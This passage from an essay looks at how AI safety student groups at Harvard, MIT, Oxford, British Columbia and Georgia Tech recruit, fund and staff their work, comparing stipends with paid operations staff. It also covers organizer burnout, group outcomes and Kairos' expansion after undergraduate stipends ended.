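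Unpaid students face many of the same pressures. One commenter on Banerjee's post had met a new member of a university group who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause. When asked for their actual priority, the member said mental health, and seemed guilty about it and afraid that others would judge them. Another commenter noted that new AI safety researchers are much easier for a local group to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions, which gives any organizer who wants to succeed a reason to push students toward AI safety. Pay may add to these pressures, but nobody has measured by how much.

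### Recruiting pressure in AI safety groups

Much of Banerjee's complaint doesn't apply to AI safety groups, because they don't claim to be neutral between causes. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, describes itself on its website as "dedicated to mitigating the risks of advanced AI" and offers members a path to careers in the field. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* also openly explained why the team's founders wanted more researchers. A student who joins either group and ends up worried about AI has not been misled about the group's purpose.

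Such a group can still be one-sided about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come or which research would help. Funders also have opinions on these questions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and a small circle of funders often know each other well, which can let a few ideas dominate. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article is about professional researchers, but student organizers who hope to join them have reason to learn which views are popular.

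AI safety organizers have worried about their own recruiting since at least August 2023. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warned that the goal of getting people to contribute gave clubs, retreats and workshops an incentive to neglect whether their arguments were solid. It also noted that many people doing this outreach were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. The incentive comes from the mission, so it would apply equally to volunteers and paid organizers.

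Belief that advanced AI is close adds urgency to recruiting. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* cites a forecast by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. Human safety researchers would then be largely obsolete, so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline." The post recommends prioritizing professors and graduate students with relevant skills. By contrast, Mukobi's 2022 plan for Stanford was to recruit students broadly, "funnel" the most promising toward AI safety work and avoid approaching professors who didn't share the group's outlook.

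An organizer who accepts the deadline has less reason to spend a term helping an undecided freshman think through the arguments, and more reason to look for someone who is already convinced and can start soon. Ending undergraduate stipends does not reduce this pressure, because it comes from the forecasts.

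## Full-time staff and student volunteers: workload, burnout and results

Undergraduate stipends are gone, but AI safety groups still need people to book rooms, order dinner and read applications. Most groups leave this work to students. The groups at Harvard and MIT give much of it to employees of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that some of their organizers founded.

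### Harvard and MIT in 2022

In the summer of 2022, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read papers on AI alignment. By the end of that autumn, they had become two large groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (now the AI Safety Student Team, or AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). More than 230 people applied to their introductory program. The organizers enrolled about 130 in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term, when the organizers wrote a retrospective. By then they had also opened an office for the Harvard group, matched 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats for a total of 85 people.

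Several organizers worked on the groups mostly full-time, and over a dozen people gave more than 10 hours a week. That adds up to more than 120 hours a week, the equivalent of at least three full-time jobs. The organizers didn't mention stipends in their retrospective, but Open Philanthropy's program was open to them, so some may have received one.

Despite all this work, the groups still had some fairly basic problems. Many more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard, and the organizers weren't sure why. They suspected the later start, the lack of an office and perhaps a dislike of reading groups among MIT students. The organizers also managed tasks badly and sometimes didn't know who was doing what, which caused stress and duplicated work.

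### What CBAI's staff do

Kuhan Jeyapragasan and Trevor Levin, who had organized the retreats, founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) with two others in late 2022. At its launch, CBAI advertised several full-time jobs, from co-director to operations associate, and said the area needed more office space, advanced programs and research opportunities.

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,170,000 for the Harvard and MIT groups' operating costs and $387,741 for CBAI's outreach and teaching, including its support for both groups. It gave another $550,000 for education and outreach to Harvard students and $612,470 for MAIA's operating costs and office space. These four grants add up to about $2.7 million, nearly half of what Open Philanthropy's entire organizer fellowship had been awarded by April 2024. The grants and the fellowship figure may cover different periods, but the Harvard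 and MIT groups clearly had far more money than a typical group.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown of the grants, so they show little about pay. It mentions office space only for the MIT grant, and "operating costs" could cover salaries as well as food and printing.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is now the groups' fiscal sponsor, the legal body that holds their money. According to its August 2026 job notice, *Operations Associate*, the associate orders meals, prints readings, books rooms, tracks spending and builds the schedule for the introductory program. The associate reports partly to MAIA's director and partly to CBAI's director of operations. MAIA still chooses its own programs and lists a director, a board and nine other organizers on its website, so employees have not replaced the people who run the club.

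Staff also let the groups do more. In 2022, two organizers ran two retreats in a term. CBAI's 2026 job posting for a *Workshops and Events Lead* describes five Harvard–MIT workshops a year, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests, and a plan to expand to eight.

### One salary or twelve stipends

The operations associate earns $84,000–90,000 a year, which would pay for 10 to 14 part-time stipends of 10 hours a week for 30 weeks at Open Philanthropy's last rates for US undergraduates. The table uses the middle of the stipend range, $24 an hour, and an assumed 2,000 working hours a year for the employee.

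| | One operations associate | Twelve undergraduate stipends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual cost | $84,000–90,000, plus benefits | $86,400 |
| Hours a year | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Cost per hour | $42–45, plus benefits | $24 |
| Availability | All year | Mostly in term |

The stipends' large apparent savings may be overstated, because students might have worked many of those 3,600 hours for free. Students often organize without pay, whereas few people would handle a club's logistics full-time for nothing. With the employee at $43.50 an hour, stipends are the cheaper way to get additional work only if more than 55% of the students' hours depended on the money. In the earlier example of ten organizers, only 20% did, so each additional hour cost $120. Including health insurance and CBAI's retirement contributions would raise the employee's hourly cost and lower the 55% threshold somewhat.

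Student volunteers and employees are also suited to different work. A student can persuade a friend to come to a reading group or notice that a classmate has lost interest. An employee can spend a quiet week in July fixing the membership database, and their manager can assign them dull jobs without straining a friendship. If a group has good organizers who are overloaded with logistics, I expect an employee's hours to help more than a volunteer's. But a group with nobody who can lead a discussion needs an organizer first.

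Most groups couldn't keep a full-time employee busy. Even MAIA, which has hundreds of members, takes only half to three quarters of the associate's time during semesters and about a quarter otherwise, or roughly 800 to 1,100 hours over a year with 30 weeks of term. The associate spends the rest on CBAI's own programs.

Employees leave too, and a group that depends on one may then have nobody who knows how things work. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) advertised for a part-time operations associate for the student groups in February 2026 and for a full-time one six months later. The second advertisement could reflect a departure or a growing workload. CBAI has not published figures on how long its staff stay.

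### How student-run groups cope

Organizers at Oxford, the University of British Columbia and Georgia Tech have written about running groups without this kind of staff. Their accounts don't show whether pay matters, partly because it's unclear who was paid. The former leader of Oxford's group did not mention stipends. The British Columbia founders, Lucy and Josh, called their team volunteers in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* and wrote that most of their Open Philanthropy budget went to food. But Open Philanthropy awarded stipends to individuals separately from group expenses, so members of the team may still have received them.

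The leaders of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative thanked their team for "volunteering countless hours" in 2024–25. The group did not discuss organizers' pay in its account of the following year. By then, undergraduates could no longer get new stipends from Open Philanthropy or Kairos, though graduate students still could.

The Oxford account best describes what happens when nobody is responsible for logistics. People were happy to take charge of projects they liked, and the former leader credited them with the group's biggest successes. But nobody wanted to put up posters, set up rooms, keep attendance lists or email the university. The leader felt awkward assigning these jobs to fellow students, who had not agreed to have a boss, and ended up doing many of them personally. In hindsight, the leader would have tracked the recurring tasks and shared them out from the start.

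In British Columbia, Lucy and Josh chose not to register as an official club because of the paperwork, then struggled all year to find rooms. Their team meetings also generated more ideas than anyone had time to carry out, and they eventually invited only the people each meeting needed.

Georgia Tech's group handles logistics without hiring anyone. Its leaders think a research lead shouldn't be filling in finance spreadsheets, so they give operational work to newer organizers, who start with a two-week trial. During the trial, they see who replies promptly, finishes tasks and cares enough to put in the hours. Experienced organizers then meet the new ones one-on-one every week or two. A group that gave all its logistics to an employee could no longer use that work to find future leaders, although it could test people on other work.

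### What the groups achieved

Lucy and Josh had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. About 50 people took part in their programs in the first academic year, 2024–25, and their leadership team grew from four to 12. They knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety and guessed that the group had helped cause at least some of those choices.

Their survey was less encouraging. They asked participants in the technical introductory program how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last. Josh thought the change was small, and it could be zero. If the six people missing from the last session had averaged about 2.7 at the first, their absence alone would explain the whole increase.

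Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported stronger results for 2025–26, which it called an outlier year. More than 15 members moved into paid fellowships or full-time roles, at places such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Meta's alignment team. The group accepted over 150 people to its introductory programs and grew to 50 to 100 active members.

So a student-run group can do very well when new undergraduate stipends are unavailable. But the organizers noted that almost everyone who went on to competitive fellowships had shown an early interest in AI safety, so some of the 15 might have succeeded without the group. Georgia Tech also has many technically skilled students, and about 45 people typically attended the group's speaker events in person last spring, so its organizers had more to work with than most founders do.

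Retention at Georgia Tech was close to that at Harvard and MIT in 2022. Georgia Tech's technical reading groups finished at about 50% of their starting size and its policy groups at 85%, while about 46% of the Harvard and MIT participants were still attending near the end of term. The Harvard and MIT groups had organizers working nearly full-time, discussion leaders with research experience and, at Harvard, an office. These advantages helped them teach 130 people at once but don't seem to have kept newcomers from dropping out. The groups counted attendance differently, and many of Georgia Tech's participants met online, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

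### Burnout

No one has published a burnout rate for AI safety organizers, paid or unpaid, but the Oxford leader's account shows how burnout can begin. They were already busy but took over because they felt no one else would. After about a month they weren't especially excited, but they carried on out of obligation, always behind and feeling that they were underperforming. They found this hard to admit to the rest of the team. They also badly underestimated how long tasks would take, and now advise people like themselves to double or triple their estimates.

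A stipend helps with this kind of overload only if it replaces other work. Suppose a student spends 40 hours a week studying, 10 organizing and 10 in a campus job. If a stipend lets them quit the job, their week falls from 60 hours to 50. A student without a job works 50 hours with or without the stipend. An employee who handles five hours of logistics a week would shorten either student's week by five hours.

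Many AI safety organizers also face a pressure that most club presidents don't, because they believe that AI could soon kill everyone they love. One organizer warned in early 2025 that urgency combined with powerlessness was "a recipe for burnout." Pay and help with chores such as ordering dinner won't change that belief. A mentor who has run a group before may help more, by talking an organizer out of trying to do everything. The mentoring program that Kairos ran before Pathfinder helped Lucy and Josh plan and apply for funding, and they recommended it, but they still took on too much after a successful launch event.

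Weak turnout also discourages organizers. Only two people came to a small hackathon in British Columbia, which had no mentors and was held the week before finals. At Georgia Tech, about 40 people joined self-study cohorts with mentoring on request, and only two of them still work with the group. An organizer may take such failures personally, even when the format was at fault. Georgia Tech dropped the cohorts and now runs workshops of two or three hours, which take its organizers much less effort. Again, advice from experienced people seems more useful than pay.

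Turnover makes this worse because each new leader has to learn the job from scratch. Students graduate, and some leave sooner. Lucy went to London for a research fellowship during the group's second semester, and her teammates took on more of the work. An organizer at the University of Chicago knew of three students there who had dropped out because they expected advanced AI soon. Kairos has also seen more people leave university for work in AI safety, so a group that succeeds in placing its best members can lose its next president.

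The Oxford group's leadership handover went well, which the outgoing leader attributed to luck. The group had few natural successors because it had recruited people who liked research and considered it higher-status than organizing. An employee can keep the passwords, contacts and accounts when leaders change, but can't replace a student who wants to lead. A stipend might persuade someone to take the job, with some risk of attracting people less suited to it.

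Pay could also make it harder to step back. Because stipends came as lump sums, someone who wanted to quit in February might already have received, and perhaps spent, the money for April. But a funder can ask for a replacement, whereas a volunteer who believes nobody else will do the work has to judge alone whether to leave. Nobody has compared how long paid and unpaid organizers stay, so I don't know which effect is larger.

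### Kairos' expansion

The largest test of organizing without undergraduate stipends is now under way. In September 2026, when it announced its $50 million grant, Kairos reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. The figure of 15 probably dates from late 2024, soon after Kairos took on the mentoring program from CEA. Rose closed applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024, and the last stipends were due to run out around the following summer. By the fall of 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities. Most of the growth therefore came while the last stipends were running out or after they had ended, which broadly fits the view that stipends weren't needed.

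Pathfinder's growth doesn't show that ending stipends did no harm, because the program might have grown even faster with them. Once Kairos tied funding to mentoring, many existing organizers would have joined Pathfinder even if the total number of organizers had stayed the same. Public interest in AI risk was also rising quickly. Applications to SPAR, a research program that Kairos also runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months.

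Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, and believes a large fraction of them did so mainly because of its work. But that figure includes people from SPAR, and Kairos did not give a separate figure for the student groups.

Kairos plans to have regional organizers who are not tied to a single campus, and residencies in which organizers learn from other groups and help them. It has not announced the regional organizers' pay. At the baseline that Open Philanthropy set for full-time organizers in the US, $66,000–84,000 a year, one person serving five groups would cost $13,200–16,800 per group, or about two undergraduate stipends. Each group would get at most eight hours of that person's time a week, minus travel time.

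Eight hours would be enough to handle receipts, find rooms and train a successor, but not to run reading groups. That help could be worth a lot to a small group. A regional organizer could also help a group keep going after a bad handover, which a stipend to the departing president can't do.

Kairos is also hiring staff to manage this work. Its *Head of Groups* job pays $140,000–270,000, with the top of the range for candidates in the San Francisco Bay Area. At $24 an hour, the bottom of that range would cover about 19 undergraduate stipends. Kairos is betting that one able person who improves support for a hundred groups is worth more than those stipends. It grew from three employees in January to 12 by September, and one commenter on its announcement worried that it was taking on too many new projects.

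The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which launched in July 2026, counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Its leaders, who have founded groups themselves, look for students who could start new ones and help them through the early stages. They consider the time commitment one of the two main drawbacks of founding a group, since the best candidates are often busy with other ambitious projects.

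For especially promising groups, the initiative is considering having its own team or volunteers from other groups do some of the founder's work. This would give the founder more time without putting a student on a stipend. It would also directly reduce overload, provided the volunteers aren't already struggling to run their own groups.
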